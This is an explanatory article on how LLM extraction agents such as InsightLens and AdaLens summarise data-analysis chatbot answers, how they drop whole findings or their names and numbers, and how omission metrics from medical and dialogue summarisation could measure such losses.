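# What LLM agents leave out when they summarise data-analysis answers

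## How findings are extracted from a chatbot's answer

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can analyse data for people who don't write code. A user uploads a spreadsheet, asks a question in plain English and receives a reply that mixes explanation with code, tables and charts. These replies are long, and one session can produce dozens. Some tools therefore use a second LLM to extract the findings from each reply and write each one in about a sentence.

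The second model's list is much shorter than the reply. That is why people want it, but some of what disappears is material they needed. In the cases that researchers have described, the most striking results stay and the values in between go, or a finding stays and loses its names and numbers. In what follows, the *analytical answer* is the chatbot's full reply to a question about a dataset, with its text, code, code output and charts. The *extraction agent* is the model that reads this answer and writes out its findings in short form. ("Agent" is the field's word for a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a code runner.)

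### One round, from question to stored finding

An invented example will serve throughout. An analyst has a table of smartphone listings and asks a chatbot for the average discount of each of eight brands, A to H. The chatbot writes a short program that groups the rows by brand and averages the discount column, then runs it. OpenAI describes this arrangement for ChatGPT, which for some data-analysis tasks writes and runs Python in a Jupyter notebook, a working environment that keeps earlier results in memory so that a follow-up question can build on them. The program prints eight numbers. The chatbot takes them and explains them in prose, perhaps with a bar chart, and the analytical answer is complete:

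| Brand | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average discount | 4.1% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 11.5% | 12.4% | 19.6% |

The extraction agent then takes over. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe such an agent in detail. Their system, *InsightLens*, runs it in the background of an ordinary data-analysis chat. They used an early-2024 version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, but a 2026 system divides the work in much the same way.

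The agent's prompt defines what an insight is, what counts as evidence for one, and what makes one interesting. It then briefly describes the dataset, including its title and columns, and gives a few worked examples. After each question and reply, the agent compares the reply with the earlier findings it keeps in memory and decides whether it holds a new finding or only refines an old one. Showing the same result as a different chart, for example, does not count as a new finding. The agent writes each finding as a concise sentence and attaches the smallest piece of code, output, chart or explanation that directly supports it.

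Last, the agent scores each finding for "interestingness" on two scales from 1 to 5. The semantic score reflects how important the subject looks in light of what the user is after. If the user cares about profit, the most profitable product outranks the third most profitable. The statistical score reflects how notable the numbers are, so a high correlation coefficient earns a high mark. The two combine as

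final score = 0.6 × semantic score + 0.4 × statistical score,

rounded to a whole number. A finding with a semantic 5 and a statistical 3 comes to 4.2 and gets a 4.

This score ranks the findings already on the list without removing any. But the agent receives the definition of interestingness before it picks any findings, and the design calls for both concise sentences and every insight in the reply. Those two demands conflict when there are eight averages to report. Naming only the highest and lowest is an easy compromise, though Weng and colleagues did not test whether the prompt makes the agent more likely to do this.

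In the invented example, the agent does this by recording only that brand H gives the largest average discount, 19.6%, and brand A the smallest, 4.1%. Both statements are true. A week later, a colleague who has only the list wants to know which brands discount by more than 10% on average. The right answer is F, G and H, but the colleague can identify only H. The colleague can infer that any other brand's average falls between 4.1% and 19.6%, but not which other brands exceed 10% or how many brands there were.

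How harmful this is depends on where the list goes. In InsightLens, a second agent sorts the findings by dataset column and topic, and the interface shows them beside the chat, where a reader who doubts a finding can click back to the original reply. *An LLM-Based Approach for Insight Generation in Data Analysis* (Pérez, Boukhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also uses a separate module to word the findings. Before that module runs, one component generates questions about a database and another answers them with queries in SQL, the standard database language.

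Other systems pass the findings to another agent. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for analyses that run for many steps without a human question in between. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, gives plans to several workers at once. Inside each worker, an analyzer writes code, runs it and interprets the results, and then a summarizer writes a summary and a set of "atomic insights", each linked to its evidence. These findings appear on the analyst's screen and also go back to the orchestrator as context for deciding what to analyse next. If the summarizer left out brands F and G, an orchestrator that relied on its wording would have no reason to plan a follow-up on them.

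Programming tools work this way too. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends giving research-heavy jobs to a subagent, which explores the files and returns a summary. This keeps the raw content of dozens of files out of the main conversation, but the main agent then starts from what the subagent chose to pass on.

### Why analysts want the findings pulled out

Before building InsightLens, Weng and colleagues interviewed eight data analysts, four of them senior, from fields including finance and e-commerce. Each analyst explored a dataset of 709 films with a GPT-4 chatbot that could run code, and had to produce a clear, structured report. The sessions took 60 to 80 minutes.

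The analysts worked in a similar way. They read the reply and looked at the charts, and some then scrolled back up to check the code. They copied what they wanted into a program such as Google Docs or took screenshots. When they had enough, they reviewed their notes to decide what to ask next. One analyst described the labour of "summarizing the key idea of the lengthy response", and another spent a lot of time scrolling back for code snippets in case the results had to be reproduced. Rewording a question several times made the work harder because it scattered a single finding and its evidence across several replies.

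Seven of the eight people sorted their notes into groups by hand. Three asked the chatbot to do the sorting but had to prompt it repeatedly to get a usable result. One person opened a separate conversation for sorting because the original was getting too messy. Five said they had got stuck on the same columns or topics without noticing.

An extraction agent is meant to put a short version of the chatbot's answer next to the full reply, which stays in the chat. One analyst explained that asking the chatbot for shorter replies would not be enough, because a broad question deserves a thorough analysis even though a quick answer is enough for a simple lookup.

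The interviews provide limited evidence because they covered only eight people and one film dataset, and the interviewers went on to build a tool for the needs they had identified. *I Need to Find That One Chart* (Gu, Palani and Setlur, 2026) independently supports the point about length. In that study, ten experienced data workers used ChatGPT to analyse a survey of coffee drinkers. Their conversations averaged 29.5 turns (a turn is one question and its reply), compared with two or three in large collections of everyday chatbot conversations. The average reply was about 320 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 240 English words, excluding code, tables and charts. A typical session produced 16 different charts. When the participants returned more than a week later to summarise their work, all ten had to refamiliarise themselves with it and pick out what mattered.

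The two studies disagree about who should select the findings. Weng and colleagues concluded that recording should be automatic, but nine of the ten participants in Gu and colleagues' study wanted to stay involved in writing the summary. Some said they wanted to be able to vouch for the result before an important presentation. Many also added information that an extraction agent could not have found in the chat, such as what the stakeholders had originally wanted to know. The difference may be because these participants were writing for a specific reader, either an investor or a fellow analyst, while people taking notes for themselves have less reason to check every line.

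Some evidence suggests that automatic extraction helps analysts record findings. In Weng and colleagues' later test, twelve analysts worked for 15 minutes at a time, with and without the InsightLens views. They recorded an average of 10.4 findings in one task and 11.1 in the other with the views, compared with 7.4 and 7.3 in the plain chat. These counts do not show how complete each finding was.

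### Insights, omissions and salience

Battle and Ottley (2023), in *What Exactly is an Insight?*, reviewed 41 papers, mostly on data visualisation, and found "insight" used for a remark that an analyst makes aloud, a statistical fact, a hypothesis, or a link between a result and what the analyst already knows. The statistical fact is the closest fit for extraction agents, so an *insight* here is a finding about the data stated in words, such as which brand gives the largest discount. Such findings are easy to check against the dataset. Battle and Ottley object that this definition ignores the outside knowledge that makes a number matter to somebody. Their objection applies to extraction because choosing which of eight averages to include in a short list requires that knowledge.

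An *omission* is source content that belongs in the summary but is missing from it. Deciding what belongs is difficult because a summary has to leave some things out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), which studies machine-written summaries of hospital records, separately judges whether each sentence in the record is salient and whether the summary covers it. A sentence counts as an omission only if it is salient and the summary fails to cover it.

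*Salience* is how important a person or a model takes a piece of information to be. Lin and colleagues define it as the probability that a clinician would include the information in a summary, which they estimate from thousands of summaries written by clinicians. The same definition works for data analysis, but the method is harder to apply because chatbot answers are too new for there to be decades of analyst-written summaries of them. An analyst can instead use the user's question to judge what is salient. The user in the invented example asked for the discount of *each* brand, which is a strong reason to include all eight averages. If the user had asked which brand is the most generous, the same one-line summary would have omitted nothing salient.

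Which information a model prioritises has to be inferred from its behaviour. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that shortens the permitted length of a summary step by step and tracks which questions the summary can still answer. Omissions arise where the model's priorities differ from the reader's.

An agent can leave out a whole finding, which is a *missing insight*, or report the finding without its names, values or conditions, which is a *missing detail*. An example of a missing detail would be writing only that discounts vary widely between brands. Weng and colleagues found both kinds among the 17 findings, out of 193, that their agent failed to capture properly, and they also call the second kind over-summarising. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction for agents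 that repair software, between facts that a report does not mention and facts that it mentions in too little detail to be useful.

### Two neighbouring failures

A fabrication, unlike an omission, is something in the summary that the source does not support. The extraction agent would have fabricated a finding if it had written that brand C averages 17.2%. The usual technical word is hallucination. In summarising, according to *HALoGEN* (2025), it covers any statement that is unfaithful to the source, even if it is true. Usage varies, though. *HAD* (2025) lists "information omission" as one type of hallucination, and Weng and colleagues attribute most of their system's failures to hallucinations, apparently counting the missing findings among them.

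Fabrications and omissions call for different checks. A reader can catch a fabrication by looking in the source for support for each statement in the summary. The line about brands H and A passes that check easily. For omissions, as Lin and colleagues point out, there is no fixed set of claims to verify, so the reader has to go through the whole source, decide what mattered and check whether the summary includes it. An omission can also lead to a false statement, for example if a colleague reads the line and reports that *only* brand H exceeds 10%.

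A result can also be missing from an answer because the agent never found it. *InsightBench* (Sahu, Puri and colleagues, 2024) tests data-analysis agents on 100 business datasets with planted trends, such as a steady rise in the time it takes to resolve IT incidents. The agent receives a goal, chooses its own questions, writes code to answer them and submits a list of insights, which a language model compares with the planted ones. If the rise in resolution times is not on the list, the agent may never have asked about it, its code may have gone wrong, or the trend may have been plain in the output but left out of the write-up. Only the last of these is an omission in the sense used here, but the final score is the same for all three.

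Telling them apart requires a record of the information the agent had before it wrote its summary. In the phone example, that record is the analytical answer, and its table of eight averages shows that the extraction agent caused the loss. The case would be less clear if the program had printed all eight numbers but the chatbot's prose had discussed only two. The other six would still be in the analytical answer, which includes code output, but the extraction agent would have to find them in the printout, because the chatbot had not discussed them.

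Xu and colleagues make this kind of comparison for coding agents, checking each agent's progress reports against the full log of its work. In one case, an agent was repairing Django, a widely used web framework. It worked out that on some sites, a user who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. This risk is in the log, but the progress reports do not convey it.

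## The error analysis that named the two failures

The distinction between missing insights and missing details comes from a small technical test of InsightLens. Weng and colleagues ran their extraction agent, which used gpt-4-0125-preview (a January 2024 version of GPT-4), on 100 queries about ten datasets. They labelled 193 insights in the analytical answers by hand, and the agent captured 176 of them, or 91.2%. Of the 17 failures, eight were missing insights and nine were missing details. Nobody else appears to have published such a count for this exact task.

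Sessions in the study by Gu and colleagues averaged 29.5 turns. At 17 failures per 100 queries, a session of that length would lose about five findings or parts of findings. The real number is probably lower, because people spend some turns adjusting a chart, which gives the agent nothing new to extract.

The paper by Weng and colleagues first appeared in April 2024, with an abstract that mentions the analyst interviews and a user study but no technical test. The journal *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics* published it in May 2025 under a new subtitle. The counts above come from the current version.

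### The two published examples

In one example, the chatbot's answer covered discounts for a series of brands, and the agent recorded the most striking ones and left out the brands in between. The invented phone table follows the same pattern, with only brands H and A recorded.

In the other example, the agent wrote down a finding about the "top 10" films without their titles. The finding is on the list, but it is nearly useless because anyone who asks for a top ten wants to know which films are in it.

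The brand omission is arguably worse for a human reader, because a line that gives the largest and smallest discounts looks complete. A "top 10" with no titles is visibly unfinished, so the reader knows to click back to the chat. An agent that works from the list alone can't recover the missing content in either case, though it could notice that the titles are absent and ask for them.

Whether the film example should count as a failure depends on how the list will be used. Someone who only wants every finding mentioned would accept the nine missing details, which raises the score to 185 of 193 (95.9%), but someone who plans to quote names and numbers from the list would count them as failures.

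Seventeen failures are too few to show whether the two kinds are equally common. Eight of the 17 (47%) were of one kind, but the 95% interval runs from 26% to 69%, so either kind could be twice as common as the other in a larger test.

### How precise the 91.2% is

The Wilson method, a standard way of putting an interval around a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 86% to 94% for 176 of 193. This calculation assumes that the 193 insights are independent, which they are not, because several come from the same answer. For example, an agent that reduces a list of brands to its two extremes loses all the others at once.

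Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

*m* is the average number of insights in a cluster, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of insights by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would provide the same information.

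With 193 insights from 100 queries, *m* is about 1.9. If the insights from each query were always kept or dropped together, ρ would be 1 and the 193 insights would be equivalent to 100 independent ones, giving an interval of about 84% to 95%. Clustering by dataset could matter more, because each dataset contributes about 19 insights. Even a ρ of 0.1 would leave the equivalent of only 68 independent insights and an interval of about 82% to 96%. Both values of ρ are guesses, because estimating it requires the results for each query and dataset. Still, they show that the test can't support a more precise figure than "roughly nine in ten".

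These intervals also hold only if the queries resemble the ones people really ask. A set full of rankings and breakdowns by group would give the agent more chances to drop something than a set where most answers are a single number.

### Who labelled, and what counted as one insight

The labels are a bigger worry than the sampling error. Weng and colleagues designed the agent and also did the labelling. Even if they didn't favour the agent, they probably labelled by the same definition of an insight that they had written into its prompt.

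A labeller may also skim eight averages and note only the highest and the lowest. If the agent does the same, the omission isn't counted. If the labellers had overlooked 20 insights that the agent also dropped, coverage would be 176 of 213, or 83%.

The size of one insight is also a choice. In the invented phone example, the agent records that brand H has the largest average discount and brand A the smallest, each with its percentage. The score for those two statements depends on how a labeller divides up the original answer:

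| How the labeller divides the answer | Labelled insights | Captured | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finding: the average discount of each brand | 1 | 0 | 1 missing detail |
| Two findings: the largest and the smallest discount | 2 | 2 | none |
| Eight findings: one for each brand | 8 | 2 | 6 missing insights |

The agent's output is the same in every row. In the bottom row, a single answer produces six missing insights, compared with eight in the whole published test. Weng and colleagues classed the brand discounts in the real example as a missing insight rather than a missing detail, which suggests that they divided at least some answers finely.

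The coverage result is harder to interpret because the agent wrote only 104 insights for the 100 queries, compared with 193 labelled ones. If each extracted insight could match only one label, coverage could not have exceeded 54%. At least 72 of the 176 captured insights must therefore share an extracted insight with another one.

Someone had to decide repeatedly whether a compressed sentence still contained a particular finding. A lenient judge might accept "average discounts range from 4.1% to 19.6%" as covering the finding that brand H gives the largest discount, because it includes the 19.6% figure. A strict judge would call it a missing detail because the sentence doesn't name the brand. With nearly two labelled insights for every extracted one, small differences in strictness could move the score by several points.

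Some of the merging is intended. The agent adds a refinement to an earlier finding instead of listing the finding again, and two labelled insights often fit into one sentence without losing anything, as in "H has the largest discount and A the smallest". Problems start when a third or fourth finding has to go into the same sentence.

### Where the agent's instructions may invite omission

A connection between the prompt's wording and the 17 failures is plausible in several places, but it is inferred from the design and has not been tested.

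The instruction to write each finding as a concise sentence is the most obvious possible cause of missing details. To keep a sentence short, an agent can write "the top 10 films" instead of listing the ten titles.

The definition of interestingness, by contrast, favours the most profitable product over the third, and by the same logic brand H's discount over brand F's. If the model applies that ranking while it is still selecting findings, it would keep the top of the list and drop the middle, producing missing insights like those in the brand example.

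The rule to give each finding only the minimum supporting evidence probably doesn't cause omissions, but it can make them harder to notice. For example, a small excerpt of the printed table might be enough to support the claim that brand H gives the largest discount. A reader who checks the claim against that excerpt sees that it is correct but learns nothing about brand F or G. The full table is still in the chat, but the reader needs a reason to look for it.

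Another possible explanation is the agent's memory of earlier findings. If it already contains a statement that discounts differ by brand, the agent could treat an answer with all eight averages as a refinement of that finding rather than a new one.

A good objection to this argument is that the agent captured nine in ten insights under these same instructions. GPT-4 may also have favoured striking results regardless of its prompt. A fairly easy way to separate these explanations would be to rerun the agent on the same 100 answers, once without the definition of interestingness and once without the request for concise sentences.

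Such mixed signals arise easily, as in a later extraction prompt that Gu and colleagues print in full. Their tool builds on the idea of InsightLens. They tell the model to find as "MANY" insights as possible, then remind it that quality matters more than quantity. They don't explain how to balance the two, so a middling average for brand D could count as one more insight or as a low-quality one.

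One sample insight in that prompt, "The positive rate for females is more than double that of males", gives the ratio but leaves out both rates. Another reports a peak in worldwide film revenue in 1999, and the accompanying code output shows the row for 1999 but replaces the other years with dots. Gu and colleagues included these samples to illustrate what counts as evidence, and they do that well. But a model that imitates them closely would learn to report the peak without the values around it.

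Other parts of the same prompt, by contrast, encourage fuller findings. Its list of eleven insight types includes "distribution", defined partly as a breakdown across all the values of an attribute, so a finding with all eight brand averages would fit. A sample output from a real conversation gives the count and percentage for each of the three largest age groups of coffee drinkers, which together make up about 85% of respondents. Leaving out the other groups was acceptable because the user had asked for the top three.

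### The diagnosis of hallucination

Weng and colleagues blame hallucination for most of their system's failures. Hallucination explains invented attributes well, where the model links a finding to a dataset column that does not exist, but it explains the omissions much less well. "Brand H gives the largest discount" is true and the source supports it. The same holds for a statement about the top ten films that omits their titles. The agent's mistake in these cases was in selecting what to include, since it invented nothing.

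If "hallucination" is used broadly enough to include omissions, the diagnosis is defensible but no longer explains the failures. It also suggests the wrong fix, because checking each statement against the source would find no error in either published example.

The prompt from Gu and colleagues has the same imbalance. It forbids making up insights or insight types, excludes irrelevant insights and requires evidence that bears directly on each finding. The only instruction in the other direction is to find many insights, and it comes with a qualification about quality. The prohibitions may well reduce fabrication, but none of them instructs the model to go back and look for brand F, and a model that follows them very strictly might leave out a finding it could have reported safely.

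In the brand example, the model may have overlooked the middle brands, judged them unimportant, considered them covered by a more general statement, or run out of room in its concise sentence. These explanations, and possibly others, would all produce the same output. Asking the agent afterwards for brand F's discount, with the original answer still available, would show whether it could find the value, but not why it left the value off the list.

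### What a 2024 model can show about current ones

Nobody can now repeat the test on the same model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0125-preview, and a user in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum, confirms that it is gone. Repeating the test on a current model would be more useful, but nobody appears to have done so.

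The 91.2% figure therefore describes a retired model and is a poor estimate for today's tools. The two kinds of failure are more likely to have persisted. A more capable model will probably overlook less, but it has just as little room when it has to fit eight averages into one concise sentence.

*DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that carry out research tasks for businesses, shows a hint of improvement. The agents should recover planted insights, and in a comparison on three of these insights, GPT-5 seemed better at extracting fine details than Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. Weaker models often gave a correct number without its period or business context, which the benchmark scores as a failure. This resembles leaving out a detail, but the agents first had to find the information, so some of the losses may have happened before they wrote anything. Three insights are also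 a very small sample.

Gu and colleagues' tool comes closer to the original task, since it uses GPT-4o to extract insights from data-analysis chats. They refined and tested its prompts on two hand-labelled conversations, which is too few for a reliable coverage rate. The extracted insights clustered in the first tenth of the conversations, while code appeared evenly throughout. The most likely reason is that people begin by asking for an overview of the dataset, and such overviews are full of simple facts. Data tables also clustered at the start, and the model's selection of insights had no influence on where those appeared. However, the model may also have missed insights in later turns, because it extracts them from a whole conversation in one pass.

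AdaLens, the system for long-running analyses, is the most recent of these tools. It runs on Gemini 3.1 models, and the lighter Flash-Lite version does the workers' analysis and writes up their findings. Liu and colleagues kept the idea of scoring importance. Their score combines statistical measures with a language model's judgement of how interesting a finding is, and it sets the size of the finding's on-screen symbol. They evaluated the system through two case studies and a usability study, so they have no coverage figure to compare with the 91.2%.

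One case study contains a finding that looks much like the brand example. A sports analyst used AdaLens to explore tracking data from a basketball game between the Cavaliers and the Warriors. The system reported far more blocked shots between Andrew Bogut and LeBron James in the first period than in the third. Its one-sentence finding has no counts and doesn't mention the second and fourth periods. There may have been nothing to report for those periods, and the evidence linked to the finding may include the numbers. But a reader with only that sentence could not tell whether the difference was six blocks against one or three against one.

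In the other case study, keeping only the top results seems to have done little harm. A social media analyst wanted to know which columns of a Twitter dataset were related to an unexplained popularity score. The summary listed the three most strongly related columns: the numbers of posts, media items and followers. The analyst then asked for a formula based on those three alone. The resulting model accounted for about 95% of the variation in the score, which left little for any omitted column to explain.

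## How omissions are defined and counted

AdaLens left something out in both of its case studies, but only the omitted basketball finding seems to have mattered to the reader. Anyone who counts omissions therefore needs a rule for which ones are errors.

### When leaving something out is an error

The clearest standard is the request, which in the phone example makes all eight brands part of the answer.

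Many requests are vaguer than that, and then what the summary should include depends on the reader's task. The colleague who wants to know which brands discount by more than 10% needs F, G and H but not A. If nobody knows who will read the list or why, the summary should include what a competent analyst would have put in the write-up. On this view, an omission is an error if the analytical answer contains the information, one of these standards requires it, and the reader can't work it out from the summary.

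Medical researchers have not agreed on a single standard either. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists several definitions of a complete answer to a patient's question. Some researchers compare the answer with a reference answer, and others check whether it addresses every part of the question. The paper's own definition treats an answer as incomplete if the missing information could lead the patient to an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. Data analysis has no comparable harm that applies to every question, so whether an omission counts has to depend more on what the user asked for.

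The choice of standard can more than double the count. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 192 machine-written summaries of conversations between people and AI assistants. Under the looser of two rules, a summary was incomplete if it failed to acknowledge any one of the turns, and 29.7% of the summaries were incomplete. Under the stricter rule, any missing detail except a greeting made a summary incomplete, and the figure rose to 73.4%. Ramnath and colleagues call the stricter rule unrealistic and leave the definitions in between to people who know the field.

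There is a good case against a strict definition of omission. A list that repeats every number saves the reader little effort, and in tools such as InsightLens the original is one click away. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, a measure of omissions in medical notes, point out that irrelevant information should be left out. Good human notes are selective too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested an automatic checker that flags a clinical note if a critical fact is missing. When they extended it to moderately important facts, it caught more than twice as many faulty notes, but it also flagged 35.7% of the sound ones.

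The argument for brevity works well for broad questions and for readers who keep the original open. It is much weaker for the phone example, because the user asked for each brand and all eight averages fit into one sentence of about twenty words. It also fails when the next reader is another agent that receives only the list.

### One summary, four scores

Two measures come up repeatedly. *Coverage* is the share of the findings labelled in the source that the summary contains. *Item recall* is the share of individual named items or values in the source that a reader can get from the summary. Here is the invented extraction, which records only brands H and A, under four scoring rules:

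| Scoring rule | Captured | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Item recall, with each brand's average counting once | 2 of 8 items | 25% |
| Item recall, with weight 3 for each extreme and 1 for each other brand | 6 of 12 points | 50% |
| Coverage of three insights: the highest, the lowest and the middle group | 2 of 3 insights | 67% |
| Coverage of one insight: discounts vary by brand | 1 of 1 insight | 100% |

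None of these is a miscalculation. Weighting is common and often sensible, but the weight of 3 is arbitrary. With a weight of *w* for each extreme, the score is 2*w* / (2*w* + 6), which rises from 25% at *w* = 1 to 75% at *w* = 9. An evaluator who favours extremes, as the model does, can therefore choose a weight so high that the score barely reflects the omission.

The 25% score is the fairest for the request the user made. Items F, G and H are relevant to the colleague with the 10% threshold, and the list includes one of them.

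The score in the film example depends even more on the rule. A finding that mentions the "top 10" films without their titles has an item recall of 0 out of 10. But if the labeller recorded a single insight, that the analysis identified the ten best films, a lenient judge could give the same finding full coverage.

Item recall works because these answers contain lists. It is less useful when the finding is an explanation or a caveat, such as a warning that brand F has only four listings. Most benchmarks of data-analysis agents instead measure some form of coverage by comparing the agent's insights with a prepared set.

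### Splitting the source into facts

To compute either measure without a person reading everything, researchers usually break the source into *atomic facts*, statements too small to split further. They then test whether the summary *entails* each fact, meaning that the fact must be true if the summary is true.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, describe the procedure in detail. A language model extracts atomic statements from the source texts and from the response. It rewrites them so that each stands alone, replacing "it" with the thing meant, and splits any that still contain two claims. Next it scores each source statement for relevance to the user's question and discards those below a threshold. Finally it compares the remaining statements in pairs. A source statement counts as covered if some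 statement in the response entails it, and the score is

comprehensiveness = covered / (covered + uncovered).

In the phone example, the source yields eight statements of the form "brand F's average discount is 11.5%". The summary gives the figures for H (19.6%) and A (4.1%), which entail two of the eight statements, so the score is 2/8. A sentence that gave only the range from 4.1% to 19.6% would entail none.

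The relevance threshold, like a careless labeller, can hide omissions by removing the middling brands before the comparison. For this request, it has to keep all eight brands.

Pairwise comparison can also count a fact as missing when readers could infer it by combining two statements. Suppose the summary gave H's average as 19.6% and added that this was 7.2 points above G's. A reader can work out that G's average is 12.4%, but neither statement entails it alone, so the method would call it missing. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. By Dejl and colleagues' formula, a source with 100 relevant facts and a summary with 10 require 11,900 comparisons.

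Dejl and colleagues' second method takes less computation. It generates questions from the texts, answers each one once from the source and once from the response, and compares only answers to the same question. The third method gives a model the original question, the source and the response, and asks which facts the response covers and which it leaves out. In their tests it was surprisingly effective, though less robust and harder to inspect.

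Breaking text into small facts helps show which fact is missing, but it doesn't automatically make the judgements more accurate. In *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), a sentence counts as entailed only if every atomic fact in it is entailed. The best of four entailment models scored 92.4% on whole sentences and 91.7% on atomic facts, and the other three also did slightly worse on atomic facts.

If the model that lists the facts leaves brand F off the list, no later step will detect the omission. *DecMetrics* (2025) checks for such gaps by joining the atomic claims back together and estimating the probability that they support the whole original text. For a table of averages, it is easier to have a program read every row directly from the code output.

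A count of omissions also needs a rule for partly preserved facts. Schumacher and colleagues count a fact as omitted if any part of it is missing, so reducing "severe pain" to "pain" in a note is an omission. Applied to data analysis, this rule would catch every missing detail, but it can be too strict. One note recorded that a patient was trying to follow a low-salt diet but not which foods she was avoiding, and the measure counted the whole fact as omitted.

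They soften this with weights. The penalty for an omission is 1 point if the fact is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. A second penalty depends on whether other facts can substitute for the missing one. If a fact is one of *n* that point to the same underlying mechanism, the penalty for omitting it is 1/*n*, and the measure uses the larger of the two penalties. A reader who loses "fever" but still has "chills" can suspect an infection, whereas omitting the only sign of a rare illness carries the full 1-point penalty. Brand F's average also has no substitute, because the colleague can't work out from any other row in the table whether F exceeds 10%.

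Three doctors reviewed 330 of these judgements. They agreed with the measure 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how important it was. The study also tested two standard automatic scores, ROUGE (which counts overlapping words) and BERTScore (which compares meanings statistically). Neither correlated significantly with omissions in GPT-4's summaries, so a high score on either is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

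### Comparing names and numbers

A simpler method compares sets of factual entities instead of testing for entailment. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to news summaries in many languages. A software library extracts the entities from a reference summary and from the machine's summary, and those found only in the reference summary count as omitted.

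An analytical answer usually has no reference summary, but its printed output can be used instead. In the phone example, the output contains eight brand names and eight percentages. The summary includes two of each, so twelve of the sixteen items are missing. For the film list, comparing the output with the summary would show that all ten titles are missing.

Using a program to compare the set of details in the answer with the set in the summary is fast, takes little compute and is easy to audit. It works particularly well for finding missing details, but it can't check how the details fit together. A summary that swapped two brands' figures, giving brand H 4.1% and brand A 19.6%, would have the same set as the correct one. The method can also count harmless rewording as an omission, since "about 20%" doesn't match 19.6% unless the program allows for rounding. It doesn't weigh details by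 importance either, so missing row numbers and intermediate totals count as losses unless someone removes them first.

### Importance and coverage as separate questions

Like OmitEHR, *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier medical system from Stanford, separates importance from coverage. A language model rates each source sentence five times on both, using three grades worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the system averages the ratings. It shows the sentence to a clinician if importance and non-coverage both exceed their thresholds.

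Bedi and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the importance and coverage thresholds so that, on average, at most 15% of a document's true omissions are not shown. The two thresholds have to be set together, because when they set the importance threshold first and then added an untested coverage threshold, this share rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the dataset.

The properly calibrated version found about nine in ten of the labelled omissions. To do so, it showed clinicians 26% to 29% of the source sentences in two sets of short documents and 62% to 72% in three sets of longer ones, which meant rereading most of the record for the longer documents.

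In a small trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions without flags and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The share with flags rises to 79.0% if flagged omissions also count, even when the clinician ignored the flag. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way.

For OmitEHR (November 2026), Lin and colleagues stopped asking a language model what is important. They took 5,000 hospital admissions and checked which of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes had made it into the summary that a clinician wrote at the time. A model trained on these choices predicts the salience of each sentence in a new admission. The candidate omissions are

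O = TopK(S) ∩ {s : coverage(s) = 0}.

From the set of source sentences, *S*, TopK(*S*) selects the *K* sentences with the highest predicted salience, with *K* set to 100. A sentence in TopK(*S*) becomes a candidate omission if a language model judges it to be absent from the new summary.

Two clinicians reviewed candidate omissions from 25 machine-written summaries without knowing which system had proposed each one. Each system supplied its top ten per summary. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline that used a language model to judge importance. When both clinicians had to agree, the averages fell to 2.8 and 0.7.

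Past behaviour therefore looks like a better guide to importance than a model's opinion, at least for these hospital records. The 5.6 is not an omission rate, because each system had only ten slots and nobody read the complete records to count the omissions both systems missed. The reviewers also saw no decoys, so it is unclear how readily they would have confirmed a harmless candidate.

OmitEHR's coverage scale would miss some omitted details if it were used for data analysis. Its middle grade is for a source sentence that supports a claim in the summary but adds a value, time or method that the summary lacks, and the system counts this grade as covered. If an extraction agent wrote that discounts vary widely between brands, the source line giving F's 11.5% would probably get the middle grade and not be flagged. OmitEHR is designed to flag missing insights and to let many missing details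 through.

### Changing a fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) instead alters one fact in the source, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures how much less likely the summary becomes. The likelihood should fall if the summary contains the original fact, because the summary then fits the source badly, and should change little if the summary omits the fact.

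A language model does the measuring. Given a source, it assigns a probability to each successive token of the summary, and the method averages the logarithms of these probabilities. Calling that average ℓ,

dependence = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source).

If changing a detail in the source has little effect on a summary's probability, this suggests that the summary omits that detail. In one example, a speaker at a meeting reports that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. One summary keeps "nearly three quarters", while the other says "a large share". Replacing the fraction in the source with two thirds, one half or one third lowered the probability of the first summary more than that of the second, as expected. The second summary omits the fraction, which is the kind of detail that matters in data analysis.

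Karkehabadi and colleagues tested 80 such pairs of summaries with four open models and reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen summary with the omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When it averaged over up to three replacements per fact, the method reached 0.764 to 0.825, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only compared texts.

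Much of that success comes from detecting that the summary reuses the source's words. Rewording a fact without changing its meaning also changed the summary's probability. With one replacement per fact, subtracting this effect lowered the AUROC from between 0.713 and 0.779 to between 0.591 and 0.624. This drop is large, though somewhat smaller than the headline figures suggest.

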